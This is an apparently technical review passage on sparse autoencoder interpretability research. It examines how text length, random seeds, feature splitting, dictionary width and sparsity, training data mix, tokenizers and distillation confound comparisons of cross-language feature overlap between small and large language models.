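One possible cause is the token that marks the beginning of a text. No other token precedes it, so its activations are the same for every text, and they could switch on a large set of features each time. Another possible cause is the order of pooling and encoding, which Karne doesn't specify. If pooling came first, the encoder received vectors unlike any in its training data. Der and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE had an error of 0.355 on vectors averaged over a turn of conversation, compared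 with 0.162 on single tokens. This mismatch might also explain the erratic results of averaging.

Texts can remain distinguishable after max pooling. Der and colleagues pooled features from a 32,768-feature SAE trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then gave a language model the descriptions of one text's features and had it pick the matching text out of ten. It picked correctly 95% of the time with max pooling and 87% with summing. However, they didn't compare languages, and they kept only the 128 highest-ranked features for each text, whereas the overlap score counts every feature above zero.

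The saturation in Karne's results therefore probably doesn't carry over to Anthropic's much wider dictionaries. A paragraph can activate only a tiny part of them, and Anthropic's scores are about 0.3 at most, far below saturation. The dependence on firing rate and text length does carry over, and the effect of text length may be stronger, because a wide dictionary tends to have many specific features that rarely fire, and their overlap is the most sensitive to the number of tokens.

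Scoring only the last token avoids this accumulation, because each text contributes one position however long it is. The model has also processed the whole text by that point. But this method leaves out features that were active only at earlier tokens, so each comparison rests on few features, some of which may relate only to the end of a sentence.

### Longer texts

In September 2025, Anthropic returned to its multilingual experiment and found that overlap increases with sample length. It considered two explanations. Longer samples might contain more activations unrelated to meaning, such as weak misfires or features for position in the text. Or the model might build a fuller representation as it processes more text, and that representation might be more similar across languages.

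To decide between them, Anthropic compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. Sentences are about equally long at both ends of a paragraph, so token count could not explain a difference in overlap. The last sentences generally overlapped more. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the first sentences overlapped more. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model has a richer understanding later in the text, which makes translations more similar and unrelated texts more distinct. It presented the work as preliminary.

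The result for translations is good evidence that context matters. It also fits what Lubana and colleagues found when they estimated how many dimensions the activations of two other language models occupy at each position in a text. The number rose steadily from the beginning of the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data without this build-up.

The result for unrelated texts is weaker evidence because position features could also produce it. First sentences always begin at the same position, while last sentences may begin at quite different positions if one paragraph is longer, so unrelated first sentences would share more position features. This can't explain why translated sentences overlap more at the end, and if anything it would make that difference smaller.

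However, the test doesn't show how much of the original trend comes from richer representations. Accumulation also makes overlap rise with length, as in the table of firing rates, even without misfires or better understanding. Anthropic compared single sentences, which held accumulation roughly constant, so the experiment cannot measure its contribution. First and last sentences also differ in content. A more direct test would score the same sentence with and without the rest of its paragraph before it.

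Comparisons across model sizes depend on whether larger models gain more from longer text than smaller ones, and research on prediction gives some reason to expect a difference. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), larger models predicted better at every position except the first token, and their predictions improved more quickly over the early tokens. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), prediction error fell as the context grew, and fell faster for larger models. Each doubling of the context removed about 30% of the reducible error of a 70-billion-parameter model.

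Neither study measured overlap between languages, and their results suggest different patterns. If a larger model mainly needs less text to identify a passage's topic, its lead in overlap should be greatest in short texts and shrink as the smaller model catches up. If it keeps gaining more from each additional sentence, its lead should grow with length. In both cases, "more than twice" would hold only for texts of a certain length. The lead would still be a real difference between the models, but it might reflect better use of context more than a larger number of multilingual features.

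Anthropic's September note doesn't compare models of different sizes, so the effect of text length on the gap between Haiku and 18L is unknown. Plotting overlap against length for both models would help, especially with one score that counts only the last token's features and another that counts features from the whole text. If the gap grows with length in the last-token score, the larger model is probably using context better. If the gap changes only in the whole-text score, it is more likely that features are accumulating over the text, and the difference in L0 between the two dictionaries could be responsible.

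## How separately trained dictionaries differ, and what an equal budget means

Chance also affects which features a dictionary learns, because training starts from random weights. Two dictionaries can differ even when trained on the same model and text with the same settings. If the models differ, the researcher also has to decide which settings count as equivalent, and there are several reasonable ways to do so.

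### Variation between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Features come in no particular order, so they paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as recurring if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

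A dictionary is one of many possible selections from what a model represents, and training another with a different random seed gives a partly different set of features. In Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 recurred when the seed changed. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, 42% recurred in a dictionary of 32,768. When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. TopK dictionaries varied more than dictionaries trained with ReLU and an older sparsity penalty, even at similar sparsity. Some of the features that failed to recur were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

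The lower figure for Llama may not be due to the model's size, because features in wider dictionaries also recur less. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across seeds at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the widest dictionary also had twice as many active features.

The recurrence rate also depends on how the dictionaries are trained, as well as on their width and on the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9 for matching features. In its dictionaries of 16,384 features, the share of matching features rose during training and reached 20% after 200 million activations. Dictionaries trained repeatedly on the same 12,288 activations had almost no features in common.

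In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked how often each feature had a close match in the other dictionaries. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred in nearly every dictionary and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

Removing the stable features, which recurred at least 95% of the time, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features, which recurred at most 5% of the time. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they tended to respond to the surface form of the text. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

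Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space under every seed, so they weren't just noise. Each dictionary divided up that region differently.

### How much the seed could change the overlap score

Researchers score overlap within one dictionary, so the score can stay stable when a new seed replaces many individual features but leaves the proportion of multilingual ones unchanged.

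A rough calculation shows how little a purely random replacement would matter. Suppose a new seed replaces every feature, and each feature active on a text has the same probability $\varphi$ of also being active on the translation. If the text has $n$ active features, the standard deviation of its shared fraction across seeds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)}{n}}$$

With $\varphi = 0.5$ and 22 active features, the average in Karne's data, the spread is 0.11. Averaging over 300 texts reduces it to 0.006 if the texts have no features in common. Real texts do share features, so the spread would be larger, but probably still far too small to double a score.

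A seed could have a bigger effect if it changes how a dictionary divides up a region. Suppose the region for words about size varies by both meaning and language. One dictionary could learn one feature for "large" and one for "small", each active in both French and Chinese. A second could learn one feature for French size words and one for Chinese size words. The overlap between languages among these features would be high in the first dictionary and zero in the second.

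The number of unstable features could also affect the overlap score. Features for substrings mostly belong to one script, so they enlarge the union of two active sets without adding to the intersection. They may have little effect on the model's predictions, but the overlap score counts them as much as any other feature. Wider dictionaries seem to have more unstable features, which is one reason to expect lower scores from them.

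No published study appears to have measured how much the overlap between languages varies across dictionary seeds. Anthropic's comparison has one curve per model and language pair and doesn't show this variation. Public collections of dictionaries may not show it either. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection, which covers the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed.

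### Small changes in wording

A small change in the text can also change the set of active features a lot, even when the dictionary stays the same. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put nouns into short sentences such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives, and compared the features active on the noun itself before and after. The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features, so a phrase like "yellow shovel" doesn't simply keep the features of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The trends were broadly similar across the Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

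Much of this loss seems to come from features dropping just below their thresholds. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active at an earlier layer were close to zero on the noun, rather than strongly negative.

If the adjectives switch on as many features as they switch off, a loss of 20–60% corresponds to an overlap between 0.67 and 0.25. Karne's 0.39 for English and reworded Russian is within this range. The two experiments scored different kinds of text, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that translations can have a low overlap even if the languages have few language-specific features.

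The overlap between two wordings in the same language is therefore a useful control. Karne's scores, as shared fractions, are 0.77 for English paraphrases and 0.56 for English and Russian, which is 73% of the paraphrase score. If a larger model's set of active features changes less under rewording, its raw overlap between languages will rise for a reason unrelated to language. Dividing that overlap by the paraphrase score would remove much of this effect.

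### Feature splitting

Width probably affects the score mainly through feature splitting, in which several specific features in a wide dictionary can replace one broad feature in a narrow one. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this effect and adds that the specific features may reflect real structure in the model, or may only help the dictionary meet its training objective. A wider dictionary therefore isn't necessarily more accurate.

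A narrow dictionary might have a single "large" feature that fires on English "large", French "grand" and Chinese "大". It would describe each word with two active features, one for the meaning and one for the language. A wide dictionary has room for a separate "large" feature in each language, so it can describe each word with one active feature. Training rewards having few active features, so it favors this split if the words are common enough. The model's activations are the same in both cases, but in the wide dictionary the languages don't share a "large" feature.

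Splitting shared features by language can lower the score considerably. If a text and its translation each have ten active features and share six, their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. If two of the six split by language, the texts share only four, and the overlap falls to 4/16, or 0.25. In general, if a fraction $s$ of the shared features splits by language and the number of active features stays the same, the shared fraction of each text's active features falls from $\varphi$ to $\varphi(1-s)$.

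A feature can also split by meaning, for instance into one for large objects and another for large numbers. A text and its translation normally use a word in the same sense, so their overlap would hardly change. Unrelated texts would be less likely to share the narrower features, so the baseline would fall. Both kinds of splitting may occur in Gemma-3-27B, where a wider dictionary lowered all of Karne's overlap scores.

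Absorption is a related problem, in which the broad feature remains in the dictionary but doesn't fire where a more specific feature fires. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Similarly, a "large" feature might fire in English and French but not in Chinese. The review reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

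Karne found that features whose labels described content failed to fire on Serbian translations up to four times as often as on English rewordings, which looks like an effect of absorption. But the model may instead represent Serbian content less well, which fits Karne's finding that the failures correlated with estimates of how much training text each language had.

Splitting has complicated at least one other comparison between models. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a smaller percentage of features passed a set of tests in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B. The paper discusses the difference in dictionary size as a possible cause: Llama's dictionary had 32,768 features and Gemma's had 16,384. A larger dictionary lowers the percentage even if the same number of features pass, and each part of a split feature scores lower than the whole feature would.

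### The language mix of the training text

The text used to train a dictionary largely determines which languages get features of their own. Suppose a word for "large" makes up one in 100,000 tokens in every language, and the training text is 70% English and 0.1% Chinese. A feature for "large" in English would fire about 70 times in 10 million tokens, while a feature for "large" in Chinese would fire once in 100 million tokens on average. Gao and colleagues treat a feature as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, so they would count the Chinese feature as dead most of the time.

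This can raise or lower the overlap score. If the dictionary has few features specific to Chinese, Chinese text will mostly activate features that English also uses, and the overlap will be high. But if the dictionary has split the feature for "large" by language and kept only the English version, it has no good feature for the Chinese word, and the overlap will be low. Reconstruction error on Chinese text may then be much higher than the average.

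Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, tested the effect of the language mix directly. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on multilingual Wikipedia text, with the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens (2.1 billion). They then used the features to steer each model into writing in each of 21 languages.

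Steering with the multilingual SAEs gave better control and better text on Gemma, with smaller gains on Llama. Al Ghussin and colleagues argue that English-only dictionaries represent features of less common languages and connections between languages weakly or not at all. The result shows that the language mix matters, but because it comes from steering rather than translation overlap, it doesn't show whether changing the mix would raise or lower the overlap score.

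The effect probably depends on the language pair. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 503 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were associated with more than one of 15 languages. Closely related languages tended to share more of them, so text in one language may supply useful features for related languages. A dictionary trained mainly on European languages could represent French well and Chinese poorly. This would most affect the Chinese pairs, where Anthropic found the largest gap between its two models.

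### Matching width or expansion factor

Researchers can train both dictionaries on the same text, but they have to choose a size, a sparsity and a training time for each. The table lists five rules for giving two models an equal budget. The last column is a best guess at how each rule would bias the larger model's score if both models really shared features across languages to the same extent.

| Kept equal | Free to vary | Likely effect on the larger model's overlap |
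|---|---|---|
| Width | Expansion factor, reconstruction error | Higher |
| Expansion factor | Width, reconstruction error | Unclear |
| L0 | Share of the dictionary that is active, reconstruction error | Lower, if the larger model needs more active features |
| Reconstruction error | Width, L0 | Lower, if the researcher widens the dictionary to reach it |
| Training compute | Width, number of training tokens | Unclear |

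At equal width, the larger model's dictionary is relatively coarse. Larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models also gain less from each increase in width. The larger model's dictionary is therefore more likely to have a single feature for the concept "large" in all languages, which would raise the model's overlap between languages.

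This bias isn't certain, because a narrow dictionary can also merge features that tend to occur together, a problem called hedging. For example, it could merge features for topics common in Chinese text with the feature for Chinese text itself, which would make the topic features more specific to Chinese and lower the overlap.

Dictionaries of equal width can differ in resolution even within one model. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Extra width helped more in some layers than in others, and the shape of the activations predicted how much it helped. In artificial data, error fell more slowly with width when the activations could vary in more independent ways around each point. Earlier research had found that the number of independent ways often peaks in a model's middle layers,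 which is also where Anthropic found the most overlap between languages. Width may therefore be an especially poor basis for comparison in the layers that matter most for this question.

A constant expansion factor widens the dictionary in proportion to the length of the model's activation vectors, but this may not be enough to match the growth in features. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the number of interpretable features rose 32-fold, from 433 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, while the vectors are less than five times as long in the larger model. This is only rough evidence, because the models come from different families and the count depends on the method.

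If the number of features in a model grows faster than the length of its vectors, a constant expansion factor still gives the larger model a coarser dictionary relative to what the model represents. But that dictionary also has more features in total, so common concepts are more likely to split by language. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Matching L0

Two dictionaries with the same L0 can differ in sparsity. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) treats raw L0 as not comparable across dictionary widths, so it also reports the percentage of the dictionary that is active. An L0 of 64 is 0.39% of a dictionary with 16,384 features but only 0.05% of one with 131,072. *ScopeSAE* instead increases the number of active features with the length of the model's vectors. These rules can give quite different L0 values for the same pair of models.

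Each model may also have its own correct L0, so giving two models the same value could be wrong for at least one of them. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. A dictionary trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, some of the learned features were mixtures of the true ones, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected all of the learned features.

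At an L0 of 5, the dictionary with mixed features had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary made of the true features (4.88). Reconstruction error therefore did not reveal the mixing, and training pushes a dictionary away from the correct features when its L0 is too low.

They found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Signs of mixing rose sharply once L0 dropped below roughly 200, and classifiers built on a few features also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs, including the ones behind Karne's main results, have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

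Mixing would probably reduce overlap between languages. When L0 is too low, each feature picks up a positive component of features that tend to occur with it and a negative component of those that tend not to. English words usually appear with other English words and rarely with Chinese ones, so a topic feature learned mostly from English text could become partly a feature for English and fire less readily on a Chinese translation. If larger models have more features active on each token, an equal L0 would cause more mixing in their dictionaries and lower their scores.

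It isn't known whether the right L0 rises with model size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested two models, both small, and found similar best values for them. Researchers could choose L0 separately for each model with the diagnostic from that study, the average absolute cosine between pairs of features in a dictionary. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In real models the low point can be broad, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the diagnostic more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one.

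### Matching reconstruction error

Matching the error seems attractive because it deals directly with the problem of a dictionary that is too coarse for its model. However, very different dictionaries can have the same error. Gao and colleagues fitted the following formula to dictionaries for one layer of GPT-4, where $M$ is the width and $k$ the number of active features:

$$L(M,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln M\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln M} + e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

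According to this formula, a dictionary of 131,072 features with 64 active and one of 524,288 features with 32 active both have an error of about 0.37. They differ by a factor of four in width and two in L0, and they could easily give different overlap scores for the same model.

The second term is a floor on the error, 0.20 with 32 active features, that widening the dictionary cannot lower. If a small model's dictionary has an error below the large model's floor, matching their errors requires either raising the large model's L0 or accepting a worse dictionary for the small model.

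Gao and colleagues also warn that comparing errors between dictionaries of different widths isn't fair, because extra features make a low error easier to reach. If a researcher matches the error by widening the larger model's dictionary, more of its features will split by language and its overlap will probably fall. If the researcher raises L0 instead, the overlap could rise or fall, depending on whether the extra active features are shared.

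Public dictionaries differ widely in how accurately they rebuild a model's activations. Qian and Scherrer measured this as 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error's length to the original activation's length. At the last token of their prompts, the result was 0.90–0.96 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.45–0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.26–0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama dictionaries fit too poorly for Qian and Scherrer to run one of their main tests, and an overlap score from dictionaries like these describes only part of the model.

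Even if two dictionaries have the same average error, one could have a much higher error on a particular language, such as Chinese, so a comparison should report the error for each language.

### Matching training compute

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the product of its width, the length of the activation vectors and the number of training tokens. If a larger model has vectors twice as long, the same compute budget allows half as many features or half as many tokens.

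For cross-layer transcoders the difference is even greater, because each feature also needs a separate output direction for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train one on a single Nvidia H100 chip for each of two Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours, which is about 18 times as long for 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens.

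A researcher also has to divide the budget between more features and longer training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that the best number of features and the best number of training steps both grow as power laws of the budget. They judged dictionaries by their training loss, which combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues consider this approach hard to justify for SAEs, because researchers want the features, not the reconstruction. Ideally, they would train for longer than the budget rule prescribes but stop before the error levels off.

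For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to reach that point grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$, so a dictionary three times as wide needs about twice as many tokens. Very similar activations also add less information than varied ones, so the number of tokens alone does not fully measure training. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) therefore models the effects of width and varied data together.

With equal compute, the larger model gets a narrower dictionary, a less well-trained one, or both. A narrower dictionary would probably raise the model's overlap score. The effect of shorter training is harder to predict, because features for rare words in less common languages are likely to be among the last to form, and their absence can raise or lower the score.

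### Anthropic's two dictionaries

The dictionaries for 18L and Haiku aren't known to satisfy any of these rules, and the published figures rule out equal width, L0 and error. Haiku's dictionary is three times as wide, so more of its features have probably split by language, which would lower Haiku's score. But its error is nearly twice as high, so the dictionary may still be too coarse for the larger model, which would raise the score. It also has more active features, which could raise or lower the score. The true difference between the models could therefore be larger or smaller than the reported factor of two.

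Shorter training is a less likely explanation for the gap. By the GPT-4 estimate, Haiku's dictionary needed about twice as many training tokens as 18L's, and it was trained on more than five times as many. The estimate is only a rough guide here because it comes from ordinary SAEs trained on a different model.

Anthropic could probably narrow down the effect of width without training anything new, because it already has dictionaries of several sizes for both models. For 18L, L0 stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, so computing the overlap at each size would come close to isolating the effect of width, although the larger dictionaries were also trained for longer. For Haiku, L0 fell as width rose, so the same calculation would mix the effects of width and L0.

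### Sweeping over widths and sparsities

A researcher can train dictionaries with many combinations of width and L0 for each model and compare all the scores, instead of choosing one matching rule. The invented figures below show why the full comparison is more informative.

| Width | Overlap in the smaller model | Overlap in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 65,000 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
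| 262,000 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

At equal width, the larger model leads by 0.05 or 0.06. If it needs a dictionary about four times as wide to reach the same reconstruction error, then matching the models on error means comparing 0.35 with 0.34 and 0.31 with 0.30, and the lead shrinks to 0.01. A researcher who trained only one dictionary per model could report either result without knowing about the other.

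The data support a general claim about the models only if the larger model leads under every reasonable rule. A sweep can also help explain a difference. Features are probably splitting by language if wider dictionaries lower the overlap between translations but leave the unrelated-text baseline unchanged, and by meaning if only the baseline falls.

The sweep should include L0 values high enough for both models, and a few seeds at one or more settings to show how large a gap could arise by chance. Four widths, four sparsities and four extra seeds at one setting require 20 dictionaries for each layer of each model. A single dictionary for several models, as in *SharedSAE* (2026), would avoid the choice of width, but each model would still have its own encoder and decoder.

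The Gemma Scope dictionaries that Zaher and colleagues analysed already form a partial sweep for two model sizes, with a range of sparsities at every layer. But most layers have only two widths, and a single seed isn't enough to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

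## What differs between small and large models besides size

Even with perfectly matched dictionaries, a higher overlap score for the larger of two models wouldn't show that its size was the cause. Developers rarely change only the number of parameters when they build a larger model. They often also train it on more text, and they may change the mixture of languages, tokenizer, number of layers or training method. Any of these could affect how many features the model shares across languages.

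### The amount of training text

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the larger models also trained on more text. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion model on 4 trillion, the 12-billion model on 12 trillion and the 27-billion model on 14 trillion. If the language mixture was the same at every size, the largest model had seven times as much text in each language as the smallest. A language making up 0.1% of the mixture would have supplied 14 billion tokens to the largest model and 2 billion to the smallest. Many of that language's words might be too rare in the smaller sample for the model to learn their English equivalents.

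Some evidence suggests that more training text brings languages closer together. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned a single language. They gave models for nine languages the same sentences in translation and measured how similarly each pair of models arranged them, using CKA, an index that equals 1 when the arrangements match. Similarity rose at every step as the training text grew from 5 megabytes to 10, 100 and 1,000. At 1,000 megabytes, it averaged 0.78 for one set of translated sentences, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were paired at random.

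The models in this series trained on 5 and 10 megabytes of text have 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes have 125 million. The step from 10 to 100 megabytes therefore mixes the effects of data and size. Similarity also rose in the other two steps, which change only the amount of data, so more text alone seems to be enough to raise it.

The study's abstract lists model scale as a second factor that strengthens alignment, but the evidence for this is weaker. Zhou and colleagues also compared five single-language models of about 1 billion parameters from different research groups. These models had an average similarity of 0.71, slightly below that of the much smaller Goldfish models on the same sentences. This isn't a fair test of size either, since the five models differ in their languages, tokenizers, architecture and training text.

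Prediction quality may also matter. Among the Goldfish models with 125 million parameters and 1,000 megabytes of text, pairs of languages whose models predicted text better also had more similar arrangements (the rank correlation between prediction error and similarity was −0.43). Neither size nor the amount of text can explain this pattern, which fits what Lindsey and colleagues suggested, that shared representations go with capability. But the languages differ in many other ways, and grammatical distance correlated more strongly with similarity (−0.64).

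A similar arrangement is also different from shared features. When Zhou and colleagues used one model's activations to look up the matching sentence in another model, they found the right translation 0.2% of the time. After a single rotation of the first model's activations, they found it 88.7% of the time. They also copied an English model's rotated activation for a country's name into a German model. The German model then gave a higher probability to that country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for activations from the German model itself and about half for random ones.

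So the separately trained models arrange sentences in much the same way but along different directions. A single multilingual model could in principle do this too, with English and Chinese content in two matching but separate sets of directions. Few of its features would then overlap across the two languages. More text probably makes it easier for a multilingual model to share features, but the study doesn't test this.

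It is unclear whether a fair comparison should give small and large models the same total amount of training text or the same amount per parameter. Gemma 3's largest model trained on more text in total than its smallest, but on only about 520 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,000. Equalizing either measure would widen the gap in the other. Equal totals are probably easier to interpret, because both models would then have the same chance to learn each word in each language.

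### The mixture of languages

The best evidence on language mixtures comes from Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), who trained their own models for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The models cover English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four versions of a 12-layer model with 178 million parameters differ only in the share of English in their training text, which is 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The other four languages split the rest equally. A fifth version was trained without English. Training used 3.55 billion tokens in total, so each language other than English supplied about 710 million tokens when English made up 20% of the text and 89 million when it made up 90%.

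They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on each model, using the same settings and equal amounts of activations from every language. The dictionaries for the 12-layer models had 24,576 features per layer and about 10 active features. These comparisons are much better matched than the one between 18L and Haiku, but each mixture seems to have had only one training run, so we don't know how much the results vary by chance.

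Harrasse and colleagues scored individual features rather than pairs of texts. For each feature $f$ they counted the short sequences in each language on which it fired, and computed the normalized entropy of the counts:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the proportion of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. A feature scores 0 if it fires in only one language, 0.43 if it fires equally often in two, and 1 if it fires equally often in all five. Each layer's score is the average over its features, with more weight given to features that fire often.

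In the 12-layer models, the average was fairly low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell toward the output. The curve had much the same shape at every share of English, including in the model without English, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6. A model evidently doesn't need a dominant language, or English in particular, to develop features that fire across languages.

But this score doesn't use translations. A feature that fires on commas in all five languages would score 1, just like a feature for the concept "large". An overlap score without the unrelated-text baseline has the same problem. A stable curve therefore doesn't mean that the models share meaning equally well under every mixture.

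Some of the circuit diagrams suggest that a heavily English training mixture can leave a particular concept unshared with one language without changing the overall curve. Harrasse and colleagues gave the models the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is" in each language. In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic circuit lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most other languages. The group did appear in the Arabic circuit when the English share was 50%. When the researchers added the group's features to the activations of a model that had failed the Arabic prompt, the model answered correctly.

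The mixture also affected how many features mark each language. Each model had a few features that fired on at least half the tokens in one language, and the dominant language had fewer than the others. In an English-heavy model, this might slightly raise the overlap for pairs that include English, since English text would activate fewer features that its translations lack.

Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from about 77% to 84% as the share of English grew, but this result is hard to interpret. By their definition, a feature belongs to a language if it fires on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to both English and French only if exactly half of its sequences were in each language, so the overlap should be close to zero. The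 reported percentages must come from some other calculation.

The experiment shows that researchers can vary the mixture while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. They would need to vary size in the same way to isolate its effect. Harrasse and colleagues also trained 4-layer models with 68.5 million parameters, but on 1.37 billion tokens of children's stories translated into all five languages, whereas the 12-layer models trained on ordinary web text. Any difference between the two sizes could come from the kind of text, the smaller amount of it, or the use of translations.

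The kind of non-English text in the training data may matter as much as the amount. Training on documents that contain a sentence and its translation directly rewards a model for connecting the two languages. The Gemma 3 training mixture includes such parallel text, but the model's technical report doesn't give the share. If a developer adds parallel text only for a larger or newer model, that model's features might overlap more across languages for that reason alone.

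### The tokenizer

A tokenizer that splits one language into more pieces makes texts in that language longer, and the added length alone can change a whole-text overlap score. Splitting also changes which features fire. The first layer can connect a single-token word with its meaning, but when a word is split, the model must first combine the fragments, which probably takes language-specific features.

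Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of text in all five languages, yet it still used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. They judged 89% of the Arabic pieces to be meaningless fragments, compared with 58% of the English ones. Much of the computation in the first layers, up to layer 3, went into reassembling Arabic words. Languages whose words the tokenizer split more had weaker connections from the input tokens to the features needed for the answer, with a correlation of −0.82. Arabic text still activated the shared features in the middle layers.

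Karne measured how splitting words into more tokens affects overlap. Serbian can be written in the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other, so the same sentence can be spelled two ways without changing its wording. Gemma 3's tokenizer uses about 1.2 tokens per English word, 2.0 per Serbian word in Latin script and 2.3 in Cyrillic. Across 300 sentences, the Cyrillic version was 5.4 tokens longer on average, and the mean overlap between the two versions was 0.73. Sentences with a larger difference in token count had slightly lower overlap, but the difference explained only about 3% of the variance in overlap and had no detectable relationship with the number of active features.

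This is good evidence that token counts don't drive the differences between sentences in Karne's own comparison, but much weaker evidence about models with different tokenizers. Both spellings of Serbian are already split into many pieces, so the comparison covers a narrow range. The correlation also can't reveal a reduction in overlap that is the same for every sentence. If splitting Cyrillic words lowered all 300 overlap scores by 0.1, the variance explained would still be 3%.

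The effect of length would probably also be stronger under Anthropic's whole-text rule than under Karne's last-token rule. All of Karne's sentences went through a model trained with one tokenizer, and the model would have learned different features with a different tokenizer.

The fourteen models built for *TokSuite* (2025) could separate these effects. They each have about 1 billion parameters and share an architecture and training corpus, but each uses a different tokenizer. The corpus has about 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion in each of four other languages. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, because giving them the same text would have meant training some for longer. Those with less efficient tokenizers therefore saw less text. Training one kind of dictionary on all fourteen models could show how much overlap varies with the tokenizer when size stays constant.

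Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so this problem mostly affects comparisons between families or between generations of one family.

### Distillation and fine-tuning

Many small models are trained partly by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to many possible next tokens. In ordinary pretraining, it learns only from the actual next token in the text. Google distilled all the Gemma 3 models, using 256 sampled tokens at each position.

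A teacher's probabilities contain information that the text alone does not. If the teacher has learned that two Serbian words are near-synonyms, it will give both a high probability in the same places, and the student can learn the connection from far fewer examples. Distillation might therefore increase feature sharing across languages in a small model and narrow its gap with a large one. But the student only has to match the teacher's output, which it could do with quite different features. There seems to be no direct evidence on which effect is stronger.

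The problem is worse if only the smaller models in a family are distilled. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits the strong results of its lightweight models to distillation from stronger ones. A small post-trained Qwen3 model therefore differs from one of the largest in training method as well as size.

18L and Haiku also differ in fine-tuning, and the language of the fine-tuning text can matter. *Multi-SFT* (2026) compares nine models fine-tuned on multilingual data with the same models fine-tuned on the original English versions of the source datasets. Seven of the nine did better on multilingual benchmarks with the multilingual data. But these benchmarks measure ability, which can improve without the model sharing more features across languages.

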